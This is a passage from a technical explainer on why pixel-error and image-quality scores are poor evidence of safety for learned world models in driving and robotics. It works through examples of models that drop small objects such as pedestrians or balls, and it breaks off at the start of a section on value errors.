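# Pixel-level prediction error and the safety of learned world models

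## What do pixel error and other image scores measure?

A world model learns to predict future observations, such as the next frames from a camera, from past ones and usually from a proposed action as well. Developers of robots and self-driving cars usually rank their world models by image scores, which measure how closely a predicted video matches the real one or how realistic it looks. Suppose two models predict the next three seconds of a street where a distant pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. Model A renders the brickwork, parked cars and shadows almost perfectly but omits the pedestrian. Model B makes the whole street slightly too dark but puts the pedestrian in the right place. Model A gets the better average score because the pedestrian fills very little of the frame. Yet a car that brakes only for what its model predicts would brake if it used Model B but not if it used Model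 A.

### What world models are for

*Vid2World* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$, the probability of each possible next observation given all observations $o$ and actions $a$ up to time $t$. In a camera-based model, an observation is a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Feeding each predicted frame back in as input produces a sequence of future steps called a rollout. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses a wider definition that covers any system predicting how "task-relevant aspects of the external world" change, whether it outputs pixels, 3D points or object positions. This definition excludes object detectors, which describe only the present.

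People use these models in three ways. One is planning, in which the system predicts the results of several candidate actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. PlaNet, an early model-based learning system, did this with a compact learned state instead of full images. The planner is the part of a system that chooses actions, using the model's predictions or its perceptions.

World models are also used to train a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, learned its behaviour from imagined rollouts. *WoVR* (2026) uses a world model as a simulator for training robot policies by trial and error. *GeniWorld* (2026) instead trains a robot policy on a mixture of real recordings and generated videos, then compares its success on real robots with that of a policy trained on real data alone.

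The remaining use is testing a policy before it acts in the real world. Huang and colleagues took three versions of a robot policy called RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, at 15% and at the end, and had each try to close drawers inside their world model. People then watched the generated videos and marked which attempts had succeeded. The results tracked the real-world differences between the three versions. This is encouraging, but a policy from the beginning of training is easy to tell from a finished one, and mistakes in closing a drawer do little harm.

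When a world model erases a pedestrian from its prediction, the harm depends on how the model is being used. A planner relying on the prediction makes one bad choice. A policy being trained in the model learns that it was fine to keep driving, and may repeat the mistake on every street it drives later. If the model is being used for testing, a dangerous policy passes the test.

### Pixel error

Pixel error is the average difference between predicted and true pixel values. Its commonest form is the mean squared error (MSE). For a true image with values $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a prediction with values $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

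$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Papers more often print the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which turns the same quantity into decibels, with higher values for better predictions:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. An MSE of 210 gives about 24.9 decibels. For images with the same range of values, PSNR carries no information beyond the MSE, as Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, point out. L1 error averages the absolute differences without squaring them, so a few large misses weigh less.

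All of these scores are averaged over every pixel in a frame, and then over frames and videos. *GroundedDream* (2026), a recent paper on world models for training robot policies, follows common practice by computing PSNR for each frame, averaging within each recorded robot run, and then averaging over 500 test runs. The order of these steps matters because PSNR is logarithmic. If nine frames have an MSE of 10 and a tenth has an MSE of 1,000, averaging the ten PSNR values gives 36.1 decibels, while averaging the errors first and then converting to PSNR gives 27.8. The usual order therefore reduces the effect of a single very bad frame, which matters in driving because a near miss may last only a handful of frames.

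Wang and Bovik describe assumptions implicit in using the MSE. One is that the arrangement of the pixels does not matter, because shuffling the true image and the prediction in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged. Another is that all pixels matter equally. They had human viewers in mind, but the second assumption is even worse for safety, because it gives errors in a patch of sky the same weight as errors in an equally large patch showing a child.

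### Scores built to match the human eye

The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to fix some of these problems. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways, tuning each distortion to an MSE of 210, yet the resulting images look very different. SSIM compares small patches of two images by average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after adjusting for both. The score for a frame is the average over all patch positions; *GroundedDream* uses patches 11 pixels on a side. A slightly brightened version of the boat photograph scores 0.99 out of 1, and a blurred version scores 0.71.

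LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by a neural network's internal activations instead of their pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) used a network trained for another visual task, such as classifying photographs, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS averages the squared differences between activations over image positions and adds them up over the network's layers, with weights fitted to human judgments. A lower score means the images are more similar.

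The judgments came from a collection of 484,000. In the main task, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original, taking about three seconds each time. Averaged over six test sets, squared error agreed with the human choices 63.2% of the time, SSIM 63.1%, and networks trained for classification between 67% and 69%. The figure for people themselves was 73.9%. So deep features predict what looks similar better than the older scores do. But Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of a scene out of the judgments, and they didn't ask whether a person was missing from the picture.

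An image score that agrees more closely with human viewers is not always better for safety, either. When Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait of Einstein slightly sideways, the MSE rose to 871, although the picture looked as good as before. They rightly count this as a flaw in the MSE as a measure of how good a picture looks to a viewer. But a small shift can matter for driving, because it can put a pedestrian in the car's lane instead of beside it.

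### Paired scores and realism scores

MSE, PSNR, L1, SSIM and LPIPS are used here as paired scores, meaning they compare a predicted video with the video of what really followed. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) is a realism score. It measures how closely generated videos as a group resemble real ones, without matching each to its true outcome.

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, built FVD on I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube clips. I3D turns each complete video into one list of numbers, 400 of them in the version *GroundedDream* uses. The next step is to compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists, once over the real videos ($R$) and once over the generated ones ($G$). FVD is then

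$$|\mu_R - \mu_G|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right),$$

with lower values for a closer match. The averaging here runs over the whole collection. If someone reassigned the generated videos at random among the test scenes, so that each scene got another scene's prediction, FVD would not move at all. Unterthiner and colleagues do note that FVD can register an abrupt break if each clip includes the real opening frames. A smooth and plausible wrong outcome involves no such break.

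A realism score is still useful because a recording holds only one of several possible futures. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out or stay put. If the model predicts the outcome that wasn't recorded, it does worse on a paired score, and a blurred average of the possibilities can score better than a sharp guess. But FVD has a weakness even as a measure of realism. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra et al., 2024) found that FVD rises only slightly when motion over time is badly corrupted, and that careful selection among generated videos without any motion can lower it drastically. The paper traces the bias to the I3D features, and features from newer self-supervised video models reduce it. This bias matters a good deal for street scenes, since the danger usually lies in how things move.

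The two kinds of score sometimes disagree about which model is better. *Vid2World* reports one clear case, and *Ctrl-V* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generating driving videos, reports another.

| Test videos | Model | FVD (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving (Virtual KITTI 2) | Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 331.0 | 0.285 | 0.554 | 16.6 |
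| Simulated driving (Virtual KITTI 2) | Ctrl-V | 341.4 | 0.265 | 0.584 | 17.6 |
| Real robot arm (RT-1) | Language-conditioned model | 33.7 | 0.177 | 0.812 | 22.1 |
| Real robot arm (RT-1) | AVID | 39.3 | 0.142 | 0.842 | 25.3 |

In the driving rows, Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, starts from a single frame. This version of Ctrl-V also receives the true outlines of the road users in the first three frames and the last one, which is a large hint about the outcome. All three paired scores reflect the hint, but FVD does not. The gap in FVD is only about 3%, on 200 videos, and Luo and colleagues warn that FVD is unreliable on small samples. On all three of their other datasets, this version of Ctrl-V had the better FVD. The driving rows are therefore evidence that paired scores and FVD can rank models differently, but not that they usually do.

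One of their examples is a realistic but wrong video. In the real scene, a car on the left stays beside the camera car while a silver car on the right speeds off. In the video from Stable Video Diffusion, the car on the left pulls ahead and the silver car stays beside the camera car. Both are plausible in ordinary traffic, but a planner about to change lanes would need to know which one would happen.

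### From pixels to what matters for harm

A safety-relevant variable is a feature of the situation, such as the distance to a pedestrian, where a wrong prediction can change whether harm occurs. No image score measures such a variable. Some evaluations come closer by measuring the state of the scene. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) separates these from pixel fidelity and lists measures for object detection, occupied space, geometry and trajectories. For example, *GroundedDream* tracks the target object in the generated and real videos and reports the distance between its positions in the two. This is still a paired score, but it measures a variable chosen because it matters to the task.

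In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated driving and robot scenes with current models and sorted the faults they found. These include road users who suddenly appear or disappear, such as a blue car that pops out from behind a truck. They conclude that FVD, which gives a single number for a whole collection of videos, cannot provide detailed information about any of these faults.

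Evaluation can be open-loop or closed-loop. Open-loop evaluation scores predictions against a recording, so the system's choices never change what happens next. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system act and scores what follows from its actions. The image scores above are open-loop when developers compute them on recorded test videos, while the collision rate of a simulated car under the system's control is closed-loop. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) reports both kinds for robot models. Its closed-loop figure is task success, with 15 attempts per model on each real-world task. Its image scores come from recordings of expert behaviour, because the benchmarks had no video test sets. Experts seldom drop or hit things, so an average over their recordings may include very few moments when a prediction error would hurt somebody.

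### Two ways a score can mislead

A score can rank a more dangerous model above a safer one, as it did with Models A and B. It can also give a high mark to a model that is unfit for a given use.

These failures are independent. A score might rank ten models correctly even though all ten omit pedestrians from their predictions, and the top-ranked model would still be unfit to drive a car. The two failures also require different evidence. Checking a ranking requires several models, each with a score and some measure of harm. Checking fitness requires knowing how often a particular model gets the safety-relevant variables wrong in its intended use, which a correlation across models can't show. Fitness can also change with the use. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a learned simulator may be good enough for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them, because a policy in training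 can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

The same survey calls image fidelity "necessary but insufficient" for robot manipulation. "Insufficient" is well supported, but "necessary" seems too strong as a general rule, since the survey also describes compact models that improve control without producing an interpretable image. The claim that fidelity is necessary holds better where a policy works from the generated frames. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) observes that a model can follow the robot's actions correctly and still mislead such a policy with physically implausible scenes. *World Models* (2026), another survey, finds no single metric that covers visual fidelity, physical plausibility, response to actions and usefulness for a task.

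The question here is whether an image score is good evidence of safety, not whether it is useful in general. Pixel error serves some other purposes well. For example, a sudden drop in PSNR is a sensible reason to look for a bug. Wang and Bovik list the attractions of pixel error: it takes little computation, it has no settings to adjust, its smooth mathematical form suits optimisation, and decades of published results allow comparison. They also report that Gauss, who introduced the squared error, noted that it was arbitrary with respect to the actual loss in an application.

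## How can a model with low pixel error lose the object that matters?

A model can leave out a small object while adding little to the pixel error, as the Model A example showed. Uncertainty makes this worse. When a pedestrian's path is unpredictable, the prediction with the lowest expected error may be an empty road. Both effects follow from how pixel error is calculated, but it takes experiments to measure how much they hurt trained models, and most of those experiments use video games and simulated robots rather than streets.

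### A pedestrian in 0.22% of the frame

Suppose the street frame from the earlier example is 512 pixels wide and 320 high, and the pedestrian is 12 wide and 30 high. The pedestrian then fills 360 of 163,840 pixels, or 0.22%. Let pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Model A has a mean squared error of 0.0005 on the background and erases the pedestrian. If the pedestrian differs from the road behind by 0.5, this costs a squared error of 0.25 on each of the 360 pixels. Model B gets the pedestrian exactly right but has a background error of 0.002, about what it would get by making everything 11 grey levels out of 255 too dark. Over the whole frame,

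$$\mathrm{MSE}_A = 0.9978 \times 0.0005 + 0.0022 \times 0.25 \approx 0.00105 \quad (29.8\ \text{dB}),$$

$$\mathrm{MSE}_B = 0.9978 \times 0.002 + 0.0022 \times 0 \approx 0.00200 \quad (27.0\ \text{dB}).$$

Model A wins by 2.8 decibels.

Erasing the pedestrian lowers Model A's PSNR on this frame by 3.2 decibels, from the 33.0 it would have reached by keeping the pedestrian. But a loss that size in one frame is easy to miss in an average. If a pedestrian appears in one test frame in a hundred, erasing every one of them lowers the average PSNR by 0.03 decibels.

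The penalty also depends on things that have little to do with harm. At twice the distance, the pedestrian fills a quarter as many pixels and the loss in that frame shrinks from 3.2 decibels to about 1.1, though a distant pedestrian is also less urgent. If the pedestrian is at the original distance but wears dark clothes at dusk and differs from the road by only 0.1, the loss shrinks to 0.2 decibels, even though the car would do just as much damage.

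The same arithmetic applies when a model is trained to reduce total pixel error. Predicting brickwork slightly better lowers the error more than predicting a faint pedestrian, so training does little to make a model with limited capacity use any of it for the pedestrian. An obvious remedy is to give some pixels more weight, ideally according to the consequences of getting them wrong.

### Why the best guess may be an empty road

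Now suppose the pedestrian will be in one of three places a second from now, each with a chance of one third, and that the places don't overlap. Let $b$ be the pixel value of the road and $o$ the value of the pedestrian. At a pixel in any of the three places, a prediction $y$ has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(o-y)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(b-y)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $y = b + (o-b)/3$. The prediction that minimizes squared error therefore shows three copies of the pedestrian, each with a third of the original contrast.

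The expected L1 error at each place is $\tfrac{1}{3}|o-y| + \tfrac{2}{3}|b-y|$, where $o$ is the pedestrian's pixel value and $b$ is the road's. Moving $y$ a small step from $b$ towards $o$ reduces the first term by a third of the step and increases the second by two thirds of it. So the best prediction is $y = b$ in all three places, which is an empty road.

The table compares three predictions. One unit is the cost of erasing a pedestrian who is really there.

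| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Three ghosts at a third of full contrast | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Empty road | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A sharp pedestrian in one of the three places | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Under both measures, an empty road can have a lower expected error than a sharp pedestrian drawn in one of the possible places. A wrong guess adds error twice, once where the pedestrian is missing and once where the model drew one by mistake. If each of these errors counts as 1 and the model picks the right place with probability $q$, the sharp guess has an expected error of $2(1-q)$, while the empty road has an error of 1. Drawing the pedestrian therefore reduces the expected error only when $q$ is above one half, but a careful driver would slow down at a much lower probability.

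The last row also gives the expected score of a model that samples each of the three futures with its true probability. Such a model could be very useful to a planner because repeated samples would show the pedestrian in all three places, yet no other row in the table has a higher expected squared error.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, pointed out that if a pixel has two equally likely values, squared error favours their average, even if that value almost never occurs. They expected L1 error, which favours the median, to reduce the resulting blur without removing it. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) derives the same result for a future decided by a coin toss. With exactly two equally likely outcomes, L1 error has no unique best prediction, because the halfway value has the same expected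 error as either outcome.

Minimizing L1 error erases an object completely only if every pixel contains the object in fewer than half of the possible futures. Large objects often remain visible because their possible positions overlap. In *Comparing Correspondences*, Geng, Hamilton and Owens (2021) placed a car at random positions within a band spanning 20% or 30% of the image's width and searched for the image with the lowest expected L1 error. The result was a blurred car, and the wider band produced more blur. The possible positions of a pedestrian 12 pixels wide overlap much less, since a few steps are enough to leave the original outline.

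Geng and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a loss that matches the predicted and true images by estimating how each part has shifted, and then compares the matched pixels. On driving videos from the KITTI dataset, this lowered LPIPS from 0.438 to 0.359 for a model trained with L1 error. In the toy test, it produced a sharp car in the middle of the band. This is a better picture, but it creates another safety problem because a single sharp car doesn't show a planner that the car might be somewhere else.

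Published results conflict on whether training on squared error gives the lowest squared error on new videos, as the theory suggests it should. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) reports that models trained on squared error made blurrier videos than equivalent models trained on L1 error, yet had higher PSNR. Mathieu and colleagues found higher PSNR after training on L1 error, at 28.7 decibels compared with 27.6 for squared error, measured in the moving parts of the frame. They trained on small patches from one set of videos and tested on another set, which may explain the difference. The derivation describes the best possible prediction for a known set of futures, and a trained network may fall some way short of it.

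A model trained on squared error draws each possible outcome at a contrast equal to its probability, so the least likely outcomes are the faintest. A pedestrian with a 5% chance of stepping out appears at 5% of full contrast. In the street example this is about six grey levels, roughly the size of Model A's ordinary background error. If the training recordings contain no accidents, the model may draw the pedestrian even more faintly or not at all.

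Many recent video models draw samples of the future instead of predicting an average. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* reports that object detection in predicted driving scenes improved steadily with the number of futures sampled, while a model with a single fixed prediction did not improve when run repeatedly. Sampling addresses the averaging in training, but scoring by pixel error against a single recording still favours blurred averages of possible futures.

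### Object vanishing in Dreamer agents

The Dreamer family of agents has the longest record of losing small objects. Dreamer compresses each camera frame into a latent state, and a decoder redraws the frame from that state. Training uses the error in the redrawn pixels to update the whole world model. The policy receives only the latent state, so it can't react to a ball that the state leaves out.

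Okada and Taniguchi (2020) called this failure "object vanishing" and attributed it to the weak error signal from small objects. Their alternative, Dreaming, drops the decoder from training and uses contrastive learning, which trains the model to distinguish the latent state at one moment from those at others. On Reacher-hard, a simulated task in which an arm must touch a small target, Dreamer averaged 8 points out of 1,000 and Dreaming averaged 868. On the easy version, which has a larger target, their scores were close, with 947 for Dreamer and 905 for Dreaming. This pattern is consistent with size being the problem.

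However, removing the pixel loss was not enough in Okada and Taniguchi's own tests. Dreaming also crops its training images at random, and without the cropping its score on Reacher-hard fell to 11. An earlier version of Dreamer with a simpler contrastive loss and no reconstruction scored only 115. Dreaming's success therefore doesn't prove that pixel reconstruction caused Dreamer's failure, though it may well have.

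A later experiment is cleaner because it changed the background but not the object. Burchi and Timofte (2024) compared DreamerV3 with their agent MuDreamer, which learns by predicting rewards, expected future rewards and past actions instead of pixels. On a task that involved swinging a small ball into a cup, DreamerV3 scored 957.1 and MuDreamer 930.8 against a plain background. When driving videos replaced the background, MuDreamer still scored 904.5, but DreamerV3 fell to 27.9, slightly below the 31.5 of random actions. The ball was the same size in both versions, but with the videos DreamerV3 also had to use capacity to represent moving traffic.

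The effect also occurred with objects other than balls. Across 20 tasks with video backgrounds, DreamerV3 averaged a score of 83.6, compared with 517.0 for MuDreamer. DreamerV3's reconstructions of three of the tasks kept details of the background but dropped the robot's body. These results come from the researchers' own version of DreamerV3, with three training runs per task, but run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *TaskSense* (2026) still treats the problem as open, noting that performance degrades substantially when cluttered scenes or small task-relevant objects make it inefficient to preserve the whole image.

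### Lost balls in Pong

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues directly examined what such world models predict in the video game Pong. They retrained five published agents, froze their world models and studied each model separately from the policy trained alongside it. Pong is a good test because the outcome depends on one ball, which covers only a pixel or two in a 64-by-64 frame. A player's return is points won minus points lost, and ranges from −21 to 21.

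Lu and colleagues first let an outside policy, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen model for up to 512 steps. All five models made visible mistakes. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND, which generates images by removing noise step by step. TWISTER produced impossible contacts between ball and paddle, the ball reversed direction for no reason in Simulus, and STORM failed to respond to the player's actions. They picked these as typical examples and note that the same failure can occur in several models.

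They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. All five new policies lost badly, although four of the five original agents had been winning easily.

| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
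| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The problem extended beyond Pong. Across 26 Atari games, new policies did worse than the original agents in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. DIAMOND required too much compute to run on all 26 games.

The original agents may have played so well with such poor models because an agent in normal training keeps collecting real experience, which corrects its model in the situations the policy currently meets. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3's final return dropped from 1.0 to about −20, but Simulus did no worse than before, so the explanation is at best partial. Either way, an agent's good play is weak evidence that its world model would be a safe simulator for a different policy.

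To strengthen the training signal from the ball, the researchers added a second loss that covers only the ball's pixels. For a true frame $x$ and a prediction $y$, let $m_p$ be 1 at pixels that belong to the ball and 0 elsewhere. The ball-region loss is

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{\sum_p m_p (x_p - y_p)^2}{\max\left(1, \sum_p m_p\right)},$$

and the full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda L_{\text{ball}} + L_{\text{other}},$$

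where $L_{\text{other}}$ covers predictions such as rewards. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the ball count equally whether it covers two pixels or two hundred. The maximum in the denominator prevents a division by zero when there is no ball. A segmentation model, SAM2, marked the ball in the training frames, and the world model didn't need these marks afterwards.

If we use the same formula to score the models in the street example, it adds a penalty of $0.25\lambda$ to Model A and nothing to Model B. Model B therefore scores better for any $\lambda$ above about 0.004.

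Lu and colleagues trained every world model on the same 100,000 recorded steps of play, three times with the ball-region loss and three times without it. They then trained identical policies on the images these models generated. The returns below are averages in the real game.

| World model | Without ball-region loss | With ball-region loss | Selected $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 0.1 |
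| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 1.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 0.01 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.01 |

The extra loss helped four of the five models, which is good evidence that a weak signal from the ball was part of the problem. It clearly wasn't the whole problem, since every policy still lost on average. STORM's main fault was its poor response to actions, which drawing the ball better doesn't fix. Simulus's policies improved, but its generated games showed no clear improvement, so its result is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears.

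The gains will probably be smaller elsewhere. Lu and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ using the same test that they report, which makes the ball-region loss look better. DIAMOND's return depended heavily on this choice. It was −1.0 with $\lambda = 0.01$ but −18.7 with 0.1 and −20.8 with 1.0, both much worse than with no extra loss. When they repeated the experiment on recordings made by a different agent, some value of $\lambda$ again helped the same four models, but the best value changed for three of them. The first experiment, in which new policies collapsed, used only one training run for each original agent. A person also had to choose the ball as the object to protect, and such a choice is much harder on a street than in Pong because a loose dog or a patch of ice may matter as much as a pedestrian.

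The ball-region loss also changes the best guess about an uncertain future. With $\lambda = 0.1$ in the street example, an error on a pixel where the pedestrian is counts about 46 times as much as an error on the road. If the pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of three places, the best prediction then shows a pedestrian in each place at 96% of full contrast, rather than three faint images. A planner would detect the danger, but it might also brake for people who aren't there.

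The Pong models have between 10 million and 220 million parameters, which is small for a video model, but larger models lose objects too. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a test video in which Cosmos, Nvidia's video world model, stopped reconstructing a small ball after a few frames although the ball was still in view. The researchers suspect that compressing the video before prediction removed the ball because it was small. They call this explanation speculative, and the video had a much lower frame rate than the model normally handles.

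*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 video world models on scenes where an object changes and the viewpoint then moves away and back. The models did worst when the object changed without moving. When the viewpoint returned, the object could be back in its old state or missing, while the room behind it stayed sharp. Average pixel error would barely reflect this. But the cause may be the models' memory rather than their training loss, so the result is better evidence that pixel averages can miss such errors than that pixel losses cause them.

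### When a still picture scores well

A model can keep the object in the picture but lose its motion. Predicting that nothing will change can still give a low pixel error when most of the picture holds still. Mathieu and colleagues tested this prediction on clips of human activities with little movement in most of the frame. Over full frames, copying the last frame scored 30.0 decibels (higher is better), while their best trained model scored 29.6 and a model trained on squared error scored 20.1.

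One video-prediction paper considered the full-frame comparison "not really meaningful" and based its conclusions on the moving areas instead. In those areas, its best model scored 32.0 decibels and a copy of the previous frame scored 28.6. The copy had scored higher on the full frame, so changing which pixels counted reversed the ranking. On a street, a copied frame would show a pedestrian still standing on the kerb after they had stepped into the road.

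*Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a related problem in ODEWorld, a recent robot world model. ODEWorld compresses frames with a fixed image encoder and learns only how the compressed state moves from a start frame towards a goal frame. On recordings of a simulated robot arm, the original model never moved the object that the arm was supposed to carry. Retraining on the compressed states made the object move, but 68% of its movement fell in three of the 64 steps. Chen and colleagues then added losses on the decoded images and on image features, a method they call DART, which spread the motion more evenly.

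Choosing among versions of DART by L1 error alone would have favored one whose pictures showed less motion. This variant, which followed parts of the scene from frame to frame, had the lowest L1 error of any version on the five hardest recordings. Its best run reached 13.52, against 13.68 for the best run of ordinary DART. But the total change between frames in its pictures was only 19 to 31 across runs, compared with 41 to 64 for ordinary DART.

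The data from Chen and colleagues support the claim that pixel error is a poor indicator of motion, but not their stronger conclusion that it rewards stillness. Their best runs differ by about 1%, on only five recordings. In a larger test with 100 recordings, DART lowered L1 error relative to the retrained model in both matched comparisons, but total motion rose from 26 to 69 in one and fell from 58 to 47 in the other.

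A cross-fade in the same paper is more convincing evidence. It blends gradually from the start frame to the goal frame, so nothing moves. The object fades out in one place and fades in at another, like the ghosts in the street example. Over 650 recordings, the cross-fade scored 22.0 decibels, while DART scored between 19.7 and 19.8. It also beat DART on LPIPS, scoring 0.159 against DART's best of 0.190. Both methods had the goal frame, so the cross-fade had no special information.

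### Reconstruction as a training signal

Training on pixel error can still help a world model. Dreaming beat Dreamer where small objects mattered, but it did worse on three of four locomotion tasks. On Walker-walk, for example, Dreaming scored 469 and Dreamer 955. Okada and Taniguchi plausibly attribute this to the camera, which follows the robot in these three tasks. The robot stays in the middle of the picture, and its speed shows only in the movement of the floor. Dreaming could tell moments apart by the robot's posture, so its training did not require it to keep information about the floor. In one task, the checkered floor disappeared from its predictions.

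The background can be relevant to safety too, and a person who decides in advance what matters may leave it out. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) trained a version of DreamerV3 to reconstruct only the regions they had marked as relevant. In most tasks with distracting video backgrounds, it did about as well as ordinary DreamerV3 did without distractions. It fell short in Cheetah Run, where they had marked the robot's body but not the ground. Kim and colleagues suspect the model needed the ground to predict contact.

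In Kim and colleagues' experiments with automatic marking, the segmentation model sometimes missed parts of the robot, and the world model then learned to leave out the same parts. Any loss that protects chosen objects could have this problem; a driving model trained this way could learn to leave out pedestrians that its labelling software missed. Kim and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring errors at pixels where a second prediction disagreed with the segmentation model, which raised the score in Cheetah Run from 486 to 619.

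Predicting pixels gives a model a rich training signal at every step, while rewards are often rare and noisy. A model can do without pixel prediction if it has another training signal to replace it. MuDreamer, which doesn't predict pixels, matched or beat DreamerV3 on most tasks with plain backgrounds, including some locomotion tasks. But its average score fell from 784.7 to 505.4 when Burchi and Timofte removed its training to predict past actions and expected future rewards.

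A model can learn from pixels without losing small objects. Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, compared DreamerV2 with a model that also reconstructs pixels but learns to represent images and to predict what happens next in separate steps. In a task where a robot arm must reach a target, DreamerV2 failed to capture the target's position and succeeded less than 20% of the time, while the other model succeeded more than 80%. The other model also learned to predict rewards from the images, so the separation may not explain all of the improvement, but reconstructing pixels evidently did not make it lose the target.

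The robot-arm study supports the same view. Chen and colleagues trained SimVP, a conventional video predictor, on the same recordings as DART. It reached about 23.4 decibels, well above DART and the cross-fade, and also got the motion right. The three largest steps in its predictions contained 9.5% of all frame-to-frame change, against 10.1% in the real videos, and it predicted more motion for recordings that had more. Even when SimVP received only the start and goal frames, it lost less than 0.3 decibels and both motion results held. This also counts against uncertainty as the main cause of DART's stillness, because SimVP faced the same uncertain futures and learned to move the object.

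## Why can a model that is accurate on average still lead to harmful decisions?

A car's decision to brake depends on a few predictions, and a good average over a large dataset is weak evidence that those few are accurate. Better images don't solve this problem, and neither does predicting the position and speed of everything on the street instead of pixels. A planner makes the problem worse because, by choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome, it tends to choose plans whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones would be.

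### From prediction errors to value errors

The relevant theory comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error. A state $s$ describes everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian. An action $a$ is what the system does, such as braking. Each step brings a reward $r$, a number such as +1 for a metre of progress or −10,000 for a collision. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected total of discounted rewards from then on:

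$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

If no reward is larger than $R$ in size, no value can exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100R$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the simulation lemma, which turns a limit on prediction error into a limit on value error. Suppose that at every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $e$ in L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose also that the model has the rewards right. Then for every policy, the predicted value is wrong by at most

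$$\frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the largest possible value, since a wrong next state can change the estimated value by that much. The other comes from the model being able to make the same mistake at every later step.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is $99R$. No value exceeds $100R$, so the bound rules out almost nothing, even though the model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability at each step.

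The bound is loose, which is part of the problem. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the standard lemma gives half as much, $49.5R$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a bound of about $33R$ here, and proves that no smaller bound holds in general by constructing a case that reaches it. Swapping the roles of model and world turns that case into a driving hazard. The real road has a 0.5% chance per step of a crash that ends all further reward, but the model leaves the crash out, so it predicts a value of $100R$ when the true value is $67R$.

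The lemma also requires the model to be accurate at every state and action, which a low average error over a dataset doesn't guarantee. Suppose one recorded state in 10,000 is a near-collision that the model gets completely wrong, with an L1 error of 2, the largest possible. If the model is perfect everywhere else, the average error is only 0.0002. But the lemma's bound depends on the worst-case error, $e = 2$, which makes the bound useless.

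*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the lemma for average error. Its bound has a second term that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping that term below $10R$ allows hardly any departure. If the old policy braked half the time in some situation, the new one could brake only about 50.03% of the time. The value error may still be small when the bound is loose, but a good average on recorded driving doesn't guarantee this for a policy that drives differently.

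### A hazard worth a hundredth of a bit

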